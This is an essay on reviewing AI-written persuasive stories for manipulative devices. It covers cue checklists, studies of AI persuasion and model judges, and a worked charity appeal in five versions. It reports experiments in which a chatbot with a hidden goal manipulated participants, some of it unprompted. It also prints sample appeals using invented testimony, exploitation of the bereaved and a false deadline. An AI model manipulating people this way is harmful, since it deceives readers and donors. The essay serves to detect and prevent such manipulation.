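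A note at the end doesn't affect the reading experience, but it comes after the story has influenced the reader. Green and Donahue's readers kept the attitudes they had picked up from a story even after learning that it was false. Late disclosure may also reduce trust in the sender more than early disclosure does. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, everyone received an explanation afterwards, and on three of five measures trust fell more among people who had received no warning during the conversation.

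An end note is a good place to add evidence, but not to withdraw it. When critics accused Stowe of making things up, she published *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1853), a book of documents supporting her novel. The campaign could do the same in two lines by citing a source for the crash figures.

A sponsor's name on the cover takes up one line and doesn't interrupt the story, but it helps only if readers recognise it or can look it up. The group behind Nayirah's testimony called itself Citizens for a Free Kuwait, and the public could learn very little from that name about who was paying. A campaign with an unfamiliar name should also say who funds it.

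None of these experiments compared all three positions for the same story, so the choice rests partly on judgement. For Dan, the cover could read "A short story from the National Road Safety Campaign". The last page could give the source for the crash figures and say that an AI assistant wrote the text and a named editor checked it. Some readers may like the story less for that, but they are less likely to feel deceived if they hear about the AI from the campaign than from a newspaper. The assistant should refuse to invent a bereaved father for the by-line, though a marketing department might well ask for one.

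## Reviewing a draft for manipulative devices

Someone should check an AI-written story for manipulative devices before it goes out. Reviewers often work from a list of cues, which are features such as false urgency that evaluators count as signs of manipulation. The reviewer defines each cue, marks and counts every passage that contains it, and then judges each marked passage in context. This method is easy to teach and leaves a record that others can check, but it suits arguments and sales letters better than stories, so a story needs a further check.

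### Eight cues

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, listed nearly forty features that can make an AI system persuasive. After consulting outside academics, Akbulut and colleagues drew on that work to list eight manipulative cues. The table shortens their definitions and illustrates each cue with a line or event from an imaginary bad draft of Dan's story.

| Cue | Meaning | In a bad draft of Dan's story |
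|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by not acting | Dan's mother asks the reader, "How many children have you nearly killed?" |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | A police officer says that one glance in ten ends in a crash |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad qualities, or blaming it unfairly | The narrator says that boys from Dan's estate never care whom they hit |
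| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people, institutions or the news | A nurse whispers that newspapers hide most deaths caused by phones |
| Doubt in one's perception | Making people distrust their own memory or judgement | The narrator tells readers who remember driving carefully that they remember wrongly |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely and that the speaker cannot guarantee | "Sign the pledge, and your family will never get that call" |
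| Social conformity pressure | Pressing people to follow the norms of a group | Dan's whole class signs the pledge except for one boy, who eats alone |
| False urgency or scarcity | Rushing people by stressing a time limit or a shortage | The pledge closes at midnight, although the website takes signatures all year |

Some of these definitions require a passage to do something wrong. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the reviewer must check the facts before marking one. The definition of guilt has no such condition, so the reviewer would mark even a passage that reminds careless drivers of something they really did. The reviewer would also mark a story that teaches readers to distrust a fake charity, because it raises doubt about their environment. A mark is therefore a reason to reread a passage and doesn't establish that it manipulates anyone.

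The list of eight cues also lacks threats, fake expertise and cherry-picking, all of which El-Sayed and colleagues included. Cherry-picking means selecting or omitting information so that people overlook something important. It was the whole problem with the story about Martin's seat belt, so anyone reviewing fiction should add it to the list, along with invented testimony.

### Marking, counting and judging

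The reviewer reads the draft about Dan one paragraph at a time and writes the name of any cue in the margin, without yet deciding whether the passage is acceptable. Waiting to judge makes it harder to excuse a passage just because it is well written.

The reviewer then counts the paragraphs that contain at least one cue and the paragraphs that contain each kind. Nine marked paragraphs out of 30 would mean little by themselves, but if six of the nine appeal to guilt and all six come just before the pledge, the pattern is worth investigating. Counts also help to compare two versions of a story. They are a poor basis for passing or failing a draft, because a draft with ten marks may be fair, while a single false deadline in another can mislead every reader.

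Judging the marks takes longest. When the police officer tells Dan, "You killed her," the reviewer marks an appeal to guilt, but Dan did kill her, and the officer is talking to him. If the narrator said the same words to the reader on the last page, the narrator would be accusing someone who has probably never hurt anybody. For each mark, the reviewer should ask who is speaking to whom, whether the words are true, whether they bear on the reader's decision, and whether they make refusing unpleasant.

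It helps to have two people mark the draft separately and then discuss their differences, which are likely to be large. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### How often a model uses the cues

In nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, Akbulut and colleagues assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either to a chat with a persuasive model or to one-sided cards. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and each chat lasted at least five exchanges. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, before and after the chat or the cards. They could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the finance experiments,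 people divided imaginary money between two funds, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented supplements.

The model always had a hidden goal, but its instructions varied. When instructed to use manipulative cues, it included at least one in 30.3% of its replies. When given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, it did so in 8.8%. These figures cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked their method of detecting cues only on that subject. Fear, guilt and othering were the most common cues. In separate conversations where another model played the participant, Gemini used a cue in 1.9% of its replies when its task was just to help the participant decide.

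The 8.8% rate should concern campaigns, because someone who asks for "a story that gets drivers to sign" has also given the model only a goal. But Akbulut and colleagues say they did not assess models as tools for producing manipulative content for other influence campaigns. Readers of a story also can't argue back, so the rate in stories could be higher or lower.

More cues did not reliably increase persuasion. Among people who initially disagreed with the model about a policy, 46% switched to its side when it had only a goal, and about 49% did when it was instructed to manipulate. Chance could easily explain that difference. Of those shown the cards, 31% switched. In finance and health, instructing the model to manipulate did increase some of the effects on beliefs.

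Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while othering and doubt about one's environment were associated with more change in beliefs. These results correct an error in how the researchers filtered the data for the first version of the paper, so summaries of that version may differ. The cues weren't randomly assigned, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so the finding doesn't prove that guilt backfires. But it gives a campaign little reason to keep a guilt-inducing line on the assumption that it works.

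### Using a model as the judge

Reading every reply by hand would have taken too long, so Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label which cues each reply contained. They gave it definitions and a few labelled examples. To check its labels, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers on 499 replies, and further labels from experts and their own team.

On clear examples labelled by two to five outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. Of the cues it flagged, 92.8% were correct (precision), and it found 93.8% of all the cues (recall). The researchers also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, the judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time. Most cues in a carefully written story are probably closer to the hard cases than to the clear ones.

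In a small further check, experts agreed more with the judge (0.15) than with ordinary people (−0.05), measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured something more stable than lay opinion. That interpretation seems generous, since 0.15 is close to chance agreement.

Other checks of model judges have had middling results. In *CogManip* (2026), a model judge's scores for 1,680 dialogues correlated at 0.46 with human scores, after the researchers adjusted for some people scoring much more harshly than others. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57, apparently from fewer than twenty rated items.

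Agreement also depends on the cue. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compared a detector's counts of rhetorical techniques in articles with people's counts. Agreement was good for loaded language (kappa of 0.70 to 0.75), moderate for appeals to fear (0.45 to 0.52), and so poor for casting doubt (0.03 to 0.37) that the researchers dropped that category. A detector can often recognise loaded language from the words alone, but it may need outside facts to tell unfair doubt from justified doubt.

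The judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had models judge replies that other models had written. Half the replies had a deliberate manipulative aim, of ten kinds that included emotional manipulation and covert advertising. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind to look for, it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless replies and missed 12% of the manipulative ones. When it was told to look for manipulation in general, those rates rose to 19% and 20%. With the same general instructions, Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless replies, while OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative ones.

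Asking about one cue at a time therefore seems better, but false flags accumulate across cues. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless passages for each of eight cues, and the errors are independent, 57% of harmless passages will get at least one false flag.

All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may judge better, but newer models have not always been better. With general instructions, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 (10%) but missed more manipulation (27%).

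### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the drafts it flags. If a company has 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are manipulative, and its checker is right about 90% of each kind, it will flag 45 manipulative drafts and 95 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative drafts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable drafts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
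| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, or 32%. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because the checker has so many more acceptable drafts to be wrong about. Srivastav and colleagues express this with a standard formula:

precision = (detection rate × share manipulative) ÷ (detection rate × share manipulative + false-alarm rate × share acceptable)

If 5% of drafts are manipulative, and a checker flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 32%. If half the drafts were manipulative, the same checker's flags would be right 90% of the time. If only 1% were, its flags would be right about 8% of the time. Developers who test a checker on equal numbers of good and bad texts can therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags will be right in use, where manipulative drafts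 are rarer.

Real checkers may do worse than this imaginary one. When Srivastav and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all ten definitions at once, it flagged 21% of harmless replies and missed 18% of manipulative ones. At those rates, it would flag 41 of the company's manipulative drafts and about 200 acceptable ones.

The checker is still useful for deciding which drafts people should read first. At ten minutes a draft, reading the 140 flagged drafts takes about 23 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. It should not reject drafts by itself, because two out of three rejections would be mistakes.

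The five manipulative drafts that passed are harder to find. The company could read a random 100 of the 860 drafts that passed, but more often than not it would find none of the five. For appeals that ask for large sums or could affect someone's health, a person should read every draft.

Running a second checker on the flagged drafts helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, about 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones would remain. But two similar models may well misread the same story in the same way.

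### Tools that show readers the tactics

Some newer tools show the marks to readers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested one such interface with 488 participants, who asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw a label under each manipulative reply, and could click it to see the manipulative phrase and an explanation of how it might influence them. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for the other participants.

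However, the tool's labels came from the chatbot's own private plans, which named the tactic it would use in each reply. The tool did not have to detect the tactics itself. When the researchers had a model identify them from the text alone, its agreement with human readers was close to chance (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). The experiment shows how much accurate labels can help, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them for a text of unknown origin.

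A campaign that commissions its own story can review it more easily because it can ask the assistant to note beside each scene which device it used and what reason the device was meant to give readers. If the note for the scene with the cyclist's daughter reads "raises sign-ups", the reviewer should look at that scene first. The notes may be incomplete or wrong, so the reviewer still needs to read the story.

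*Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents a browser extension that underlines rhetorical tricks on news pages and on X (formerly Twitter). The extension names the bias behind each trick and offers a neutral rewrite, which the reader can undo with one click. In a test on 75 news articles, 63% of its detections were correct, and it found a little under half of the techniques that human annotators had marked. Kang and colleagues accepted missing some tricks to reduce false alarms, which they think damage readers' trust more. They have not yet studied whether the extension changes what readers believe. The rewrite button would also suit fiction poorly, since a story can need manipulative dialogue from a character such as Iago.

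*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes another tool, which highlights sentences containing any of 23 persuasion techniques. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 42 out of 100 overall. The score fell to 24 when every technique counted equally, so the tool presumably does badly on the rarer ones.

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach, a free program that scores a text on 15 features, including evidence, politeness and urgency. It relies mostly on word lists and fixed rules, so a user can trace each score to particular words. When people compared a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one, they agreed with the program's order in 86% of 289 cases. The program could help a writer check that a new draft is no more urgent than the old one. But it measures style, not truth, and Gong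 and colleagues say that it underrepresents irony, implicit framing and the structure of long narratives, all of which matter in a story.

### Villains and one-sided plots

Suppose a debt charity commissions a story about Maureen, who borrows from a loan shark. He tells her that she has until Friday, that everyone on the street pays, and that a decent mother wouldn't let it come to this. A reviewer would mark false urgency, social conformity pressure and guilt. But the story condemns the loan shark, and readers who recognise his tactics may be better able to resist them. Removing the speech would make the story less frightening and less useful.

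Automated checkers seem likely to make this mistake, because a story that exposes manipulation has to use the same vocabulary as manipulation. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that blocked requests merely for mentioning a harmful procedure, although the rule covered only text that gave usable details. Srivastav and colleagues found that simple classifiers often flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

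One remedy is to record who says each marked line, who hears it, and whether anything later in the story answers it. The reviewer could then set aside most of the loan shark's lines and concentrate on the lines the narrator addresses to the reader. But the story still has to correct any false claim the loan shark makes, such as that the police can jail Maureen for her debt.

The opposite failure, missing a manipulative story, is harder to notice. Suppose a quarry company asks for a short story to print in a village newsletter before a vote on its new site. In the story, Tom has been out of work for a year, and his daughter needs shoes. The quarry opens and he gets a job. In the last scene, the lights come back on in the village shop, which has been closed since spring. The story contains no threats, deadline or insults, and no character tells anyone how to vote. A reviewer with the list of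 eight cues would find nothing to mark, even with the company's name printed under the title.

The story also has no lorries, dust or objecting residents, and it doesn't give the number of jobs or how long they will last. Readers could easily conclude that the quarry would save the village without any drawbacks, although no sentence states this. If the reviewer adds cherry-picking to the list, they will know to look for such omissions, but they still won't have a passage to underline.

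### Reviewing the whole story

A second check should look at the story as a whole. I suggest asking which characters get to express their views, what the story leaves out, and what the ending rewards. To answer, the reviewer can list the characters and note what each one wants, the best reason the story gives for it, and what happens to that character.

In the quarry story, this list is short and lopsided. Tom and the shopkeeper both want the quarry for good reasons and end up better off, and nobody on the list would lose anything. A fairer version might add Ruth, who lives on the road the lorries would use and whose son has asthma. She should make her case as well as a real objector would, because a silly opponent can be worse than none. The story could also mention how many jobs the company has promised, and it could end on the night before the vote so that the plot doesn't reward one side.

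The story about the loan shark is not manipulative when judged by the same questions. Maureen and her neighbours speak as well as he does, and he loses his hold over them when she asks for help. But a reviewer should not judge a story by its ending alone. If a story makes a character's cruelty enjoyable for twenty pages, punishing him in the last paragraph may do little to change what readers enjoyed.

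One objection is that every story leaves things out, and advocates are entitled to take a side. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* openly opposes slavery, but it includes Mr Shelby, a kindly owner of the sort that defenders of slavery liked to cite, who sells Tom anyway to pay his debts. The novel is stronger for including him. A story doesn't have to represent every view, though, and Dan's doesn't need a character who argues for texting at the wheel. The reviewer should ask whether a missing person or fact would change a sensible reader's decision, as the lorries might.

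This check is slower than marking cues, and reviewers will disagree about what counts as a serious omission. Researchers tested the tools above mainly on conversations, news articles and arguments, so we don't know how well a model would answer these questions about a complete story. A model could reasonably draft the list of characters for a person to correct.

Neither a model nor a person can find every omission by reading the draft alone. Before approving the quarry story, the reviewer should read what the quarry's opponents have written, such as their leaflet or their letters to the council, and check which of their main points the story omits.

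## A worked example: one charity story in five versions

Checking a draft for omissions comes late in a job that starts with the request. The whole job comes down to twelve questions, in this order:

1. What will readers think they are reading?
2. What does the commissioner want them to believe or do?
3. What evidence supports that belief or action?
4. How much could anyone lose if the story misleads readers?
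5. Does the request aim at a weakness that makes it harder to refuse?
6. Which events happened to real people who have agreed to this telling?
7. What will readers conclude about cases outside the story?
8. Do the kind and strength of the emotion suit the facts?
9. What reasons remain without the devices that would serve a false conclusion equally well?
10. Does any line make refusing unpleasant without giving a reason to agree?
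11. What will readers know, before they respond, about the sponsor and about what is invented?
12. Who will check the final text and answer for it?

An assistant can ask the first five before writing anything. The next five concern the draft, and the last two concern its publication.

Charities already have similar lists for AI tools. In *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, Winyard, policy director at the UK's Fundraising Regulator, suggests asking who will check the results and what the charity will tell donors. One of his examples of good practice is an appeal that AI drafts and a staff member approves after checking every fact. This is sound advice, but one of the five versions below could pass such a check and still mislead most of its readers.

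### The request

Suppose a health charity asks an assistant for a 300-word story about a child with measles. It will post the story to 20,000 past donors, hoping each will give £10 for vaccinations in one rural district. The donors will expect an honest attempt to persuade them. A misleading story would cost each of them about £10, so the assistant can take the charity's word for ordinary details.

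It still needs data on measles outcomes in the district, so the charity sends its clinic records. Last year the clinics saw 1,200 children with measles. Of these, 1,100 recovered at home, 90 recovered after hospital treatment for pneumonia, nine died, and one lost her sight. The charity, its figures and the families are fictional.

### The five versions

Version A is a true and typical case. The boy's mother supplied the details and approved the text.

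> Daudi is four. When he had measles, he lay for nine days with a cloth over the window because the light hurt his eyes, and he asked whether anyone had fed the goat. His mother, Rehema, sold no fish that week or the next. Daudi is better now. Nine other children at our clinics died of measles last year. Vaccinating a child costs us £3.

Version B is a composite, and its first sentence makes that clear.

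> Musa's story combines what happened to four families we met last year. On the morning of his cousin's wedding he woke too hot to dress. The nearest clinic had shut, so his father carried him eleven kilometres to the next one. He spent six nights in hospital on oxygen. When he came home, his baby sister had the rash.

For version C, the charity asks for the strongest case in its records. Every detail about the girl is true, and her family has agreed to the story.

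> Zawadi used to draw buses. Then she caught measles, and within a month she was blind. Now she counts the seven steps from her bed to the door. This is what measles does to children here. As you read this, more children like Zawadi are falling ill.

In version D, the assistant invents a mother, and the charity prints her signature at the bottom.

> My name is Halima. I held my son Baraka for two nights while he burned with fever, and in the morning I washed him for burial. Nobody had told me there was a vaccine. I am asking you, as a mother, not to let another woman find out the way I did.

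Version E adds a paragraph to Halima's letter. The charity sends this version only to people who donated in memory of a child during the past year.

> You know what it is to bury a child. You could not save yours. Baraka's sister is still alive, and if she dies, you will remember that you had this letter in your hand. Our vaccine fund closes at midnight on Friday.

The fund has no closing date.

### Two real appeals

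Real organisations have published appeals much like B and D. FOX 13 Seattle's *School accused of 'poverty porn'* carries a 2014 CNN report on St. Joseph's Indian School, a South Dakota boarding school for about 200 Native American children. The school had no pupil called Josh Little Bear, but donors had received a letter in his name that said, "My dad drinks and hits me," and asked for help to keep children like him safe. The school was sending about 30 million pieces of mail a year and raising more than $50 million.

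Josh's letter falls between versions B and D, because the school claimed to have drawn on real events but signed the letter as one child. NonProfit PRO's *St. Joseph’s Indian School Responds to CNN’s ‘Fictitious Kids’ Claims* quotes a reply from the school that called the stories "absolutely true", but on its own website, St. Joseph's Indian School called them "based on real situations". It also said there that the photographs showed real pupils, though not the child in the letter. The school's president said it would be hard to link the stories to any one child, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *St. Joseph's Halts Fundraising Scheme but Admits No Wrongdoing* (2014).

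The president also defended the letters by pointing out that the school had included a note telling donors it had changed the child's name. That note probably made the deception worse, because a donor who reads that the name was changed will assume that everything else happened to one real child.

CNN's reporters thought the school was using the money for the right reasons. Leonard Pease, vice chairman of the nearby Crow Creek reservation, still objected that the letters "make the Indians look bad". His objection would apply even if every donor had known that Josh was invented.

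The second case is closer to D. *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, a *Guardian* article reprinted by e-mc2.gr, describes a UN video of AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in war, in which a Burundian woman appeared to testify about being raped in 1993. The UN took the video down after the *Guardian* asked about it, as PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) also reports.

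*The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), from the UN Department of Peace Operations, has set stricter rules for UN peacekeeping staff since June 2026. Staff must ask whether people could reasonably take AI-generated pictures or sound as "standing in for real people", and must not use the material if the answer is unclear. The rules do not cover written stories, but the same question works well for them. Halima stands in for a real mother. Musa would also stand in for a real person if the charity printed a realistic AI portrait beside his story, because the picture would undermine the label.

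Neither organisation went as far as version E, which would break the rule in the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice 2025* against taking advantage of donors' vulnerable circumstances.

### Where the tests disagree

| Version | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Pressure | Fitting emotion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true and typical | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
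| B: labelled composite | Pass | Depends on how unusual Musa's whole story is | Pass | Pity may be too strong | Pass |
| C: rare case as typical | Purpose is open, but readers can't see how the charity chose the case | Fail: readers will overestimate the risk of blindness | Pass | Pity suits Zawadi; the fear is too strong | Sponsor is clear, but the rarity is missing |
| D: invented testimony | Fail: readers don't know who is speaking | Fail: readers trust a witness who doesn't exist | Mostly pass | Grief suits the nine real deaths, but Baraka's is not one of them | Fail |
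| E: D aimed at the bereaved | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail: the readers have done nothing to feel guilty about | Fail |

Version A passes partly because of its figures. Without the nine deaths, readers might think that measles means a dull fortnight in bed.

Version B is harder to judge. Readers know that Musa is a composite, but not how his family's troubles compare with those of other families. His medical outcome, which is easy to check, was serious but not extremely rare. A hundred of the 1,200 children went to hospital, died or lost their sight, so about one in 12 fared at least as badly as he did.

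The problem is the rest of the story, in which one family suffers four misfortunes. Suppose each happens to one family in ten. If they were independent, only one family in 10,000 would suffer all four. The real figure would be higher because misfortunes tend to come together. A family far from an open clinic, for example, will probably also get treatment late. But the figure could still be far lower than readers imagine.

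To settle the case, the charity should check how many families went through something like the whole story. If hardly any did, the assistant can rebuild Musa from four families with similar experiences, changing only details that might identify them. The composite would protect people's privacy without adding one family's suffering to another's.

Some readers will dislike a composite however carefully the assistant builds it. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,097 people in the UK. In it, 69% found it unacceptable for charities to use AI to create fictional stories or images of the kinds of people they help, and 12% found it acceptable. When the AI stories were based on real people's experiences and checked by a person, 44% found them unacceptable and 31% acceptable. Musa's story belongs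 partly to both categories. These answers are a good reason to prefer version A when a family is willing to take part, but they don't make version B manipulative.

A fact-checker might question only one sentence in Version C, "This is what measles does to children here," and even that is literally true of one child. Removing it would not help much, because readers would still see a single case and take it as typical.

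The letter should be judged by what readers believe afterwards, which the charity could check cheaply. It could show the letter to 50 people and ask how many of every 1,000 children with measles in the district lose their sight. The right answer is about one. If most people say 100, their estimate is about 120 times too high, and the letter has misled them. If most say one or two, they have already allowed for the charity's choice of case, and the main objection to version C no longer applies. Fifty people are too few to detect a small error, but enough to detect one as large as the first.

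If the charity's writer has met only Zawadi and sincerely believes measles often blinds children, she is not a manipulator on Noggle's account, but the letter still needs the same correction.

The charity might reply that measles killed nine children, which is worse than blinding one, so readers are right to be alarmed. This is a fair point about whether to give at all, but it is less convincing when donors are choosing between charities. A false belief could lead someone who wants to prevent blindness to send her £10 to this charity instead of one that performs cataract operations.

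### Repairing C and D

Version C needs only a few more facts, placed where readers are paying most attention.

> Zawadi used to draw buses. Then she caught measles, and within a month she was blind. That is rare. Of the 1,200 children with measles who came to our clinics last year, she was the only one who lost her sight. Nine others died. Vaccination would have protected nearly all of them.

The revised letter may frighten readers less, because "That is rare" interrupts the story as dread builds. But the evidence that adding figures reduces donations has held up poorly, and the nine deaths give donors a stronger reason to help than anything in the original. The charity might lose some money, but we can't reliably estimate how much.

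Version D needs a real witness. The obvious choice is one of the nine bereaved mothers, if she wants to speak and approves the text. If none of them does, the charity could ask a nurse.

> I am a nurse at the district clinic. Last year I sat with three mothers on the nights their children died. They do not want their names in a letter, and I understand that. One of them asked me afterwards whether there was an injection for it. There was one, in a fridge forty kilometres away.

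The nurse must really have said this, and the mother she quotes must agree to be quoted. With only nine deaths in the district, neighbours could work out who the mother is even if the story doesn't name her. If she refuses, the story must leave out her question.

The story could instead keep Halima and begin with "Halima is a character we invented." That would be honest, but her plea "as a mother" would then sound odd and she could no longer count as a witness, so the nurse seems the better choice.

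Her letter loses the mother's own voice, which is the most moving thing in version D. *Who Owns the Story?* (Crombie and Girling, 2022) describes a related experiment that gives some idea of how donors respond to a real health worker. The charity Amref Health Africa posted two appeals to existing British supporters. Patrick Malachi, a community health worker in Nairobi, wrote and photographed one himself. The charity's staff produced the other, with professional photographs and a letter from the chief executive.

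Malachi's appeal drew 88 gifts from 898 people, worth £6,708, although it contained no direct request for money. The charity's appeal drew 110 gifts from 896 people, worth £6,105. Fewer people gave to Malachi's appeal, but they gave more on average. Chance could explain the difference in the number of gifts, and a few generous donors could explain the difference in the total. The appeals also covered different subjects, the care of old people and COVID-19 vaccines. The trial shows that a real worker's plain account can raise a respectable sum from people who already support a charity, but not that the nurse would raise as much as Halima.

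She may well raise less money. St. Joseph's made a great deal from letters about children who did not exist, and stopped sending them only after a national broadcaster exposed the practice. A charity should give up version D because the letter deceives donors, even though an honest one may bring in less.

Labels can also distract readers from the cause. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that only 80 of more than 400 public comments on charity campaigns with AI images engaged with the humanitarian issue. Many of the others were about authenticity or the quality of the pictures. If Musa's story were labeled, readers might argue about AI when the charity wants to talk about measles. Version A and the nurse's letter largely avoid this problem because the people in them are real.

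Version E can't be repaired. Without the targeting, the blame and the deadline, it is just version D again.

### The same events in a fiction magazine

Now suppose a writer asks the assistant to turn Halima's two nights into a short story for a fiction magazine. Nobody is raising money, and the magazine prints the story under "Fiction".

> By the second night Halima thought the fever had turned. The boy asked her to make the sounds of the bus to his uncle's, the one with a horn like a duck. She did, and then he wanted only the horn, so she did that until he slept. Towards morning her neighbour came in without knocking, looked at the bed, and blew out the lamp. Halima was annoyed with her because there was still oil in it.

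Several questions on the checklist no longer apply. Halima doesn't need to exist, since readers know the writer made her up. The story has no sponsor to name and no request to refuse. It also doesn't need to state that only nine of 1,200 children died, because fiction often follows the one person to whom something unlikely happened. Readers who choose such a story have agreed to grieve for Baraka, and the duck's horn doesn't have to give them a reason to believe or do anything.

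Facts that readers could use still have to be right, so if the neighbour tells Halima to keep water from a feverish child, the story has to make clear that this advice is wrong. Briefly mentioning another child who has recovered and is out playing would also help to prevent the impression that measles usually kills, without weakening the story.

The question of consent may also remain. Suppose the writer found the duck's horn in the charity's files, where a real mother had described her son's last night. She agreed to help with an appeal for vaccines, but not to have that night appear in a magazine under another woman's name. The writer should ask her or invent a different game. Pease's objection also applies to fiction, since a story in which everyone in the village is helpless or ignorant can insult real people without making any false claim about them.

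If the magazine printed the charity's donation form below the story, the story would become an appeal, and every question on the checklist would apply again.

### An unsigned chapter

The hardest case involves no false facts. A national vaccination campaign pays a popular novelist to put a chapter about measles into her next book, and she drafts it with an assistant. In the chapter, a mother keeps missing her daughter's vaccination for ordinary reasons, such as a shift she can't swap and a car that won't start. The girl catches measles and spends a week in hospital. Her mother sits beside the bed and works out which of the missed appointments would have protected her in time. The girl recovers, the medical details are correct, and no character lectures about vaccination. The campaign asks the novelist not to mention its name in the book.

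The chapter does well on most of the tests. Readers will come away with true beliefs about measles, the fear is proportionate, and no line pressures anyone. But it fails on hidden influence, because readers will think the novelist chose this plot for the sake of the book.

The campaign has a reasonable defence. Novelists take ideas, advice and money from many people without listing them all. Parents who distrust health authorities might also close the book if they saw the campaign's name, and their children are among those most at risk. If the chapter persuades even a few of these parents to book an appointment, that seems a large benefit for leaving one line out of the acknowledgements.

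This defence is awkward because it assumes that some parents would refuse to let the campaign persuade them, and it gets round their refusal by hiding the campaign from them. Those parents would object most if they found out. Secrecy would work just as well for a group that wanted to frighten parents away from vaccines. A reader who came across both chapters would have lost one of the few clues to which one deserved a closer check.

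The expected benefit is uncertain too, since none of the experiments on AI persuasion tested whether one chapter of a novel gets children to a clinic. A campaign needs better evidence to argue that the lives saved outweigh the secrecy.

The assistant should therefore help with the chapter and draft a line for the acknowledgements, such as "The National Vaccination Campaign paid for chapter nine." Few readers will see this line before they reach the chapter, so it protects them less than a name on the cover would. It seems enough here because it doesn't have to correct anything false. If the sponsor sold the vaccine, the line should go at the front of the book.

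If the campaign insists on secrecy, the assistant should decline to write to its brief, but can still help the novelist with a chapter about measles that she wants to write herself. The two jobs may produce very similar pages, but they differ in who decides what happens in the story. If the campaign only lends the novelist a doctor to check the symptoms, leaving out its name does little harm. If it requires the girl to fall ill, or pays only after approving the draft, readers should know about its role.
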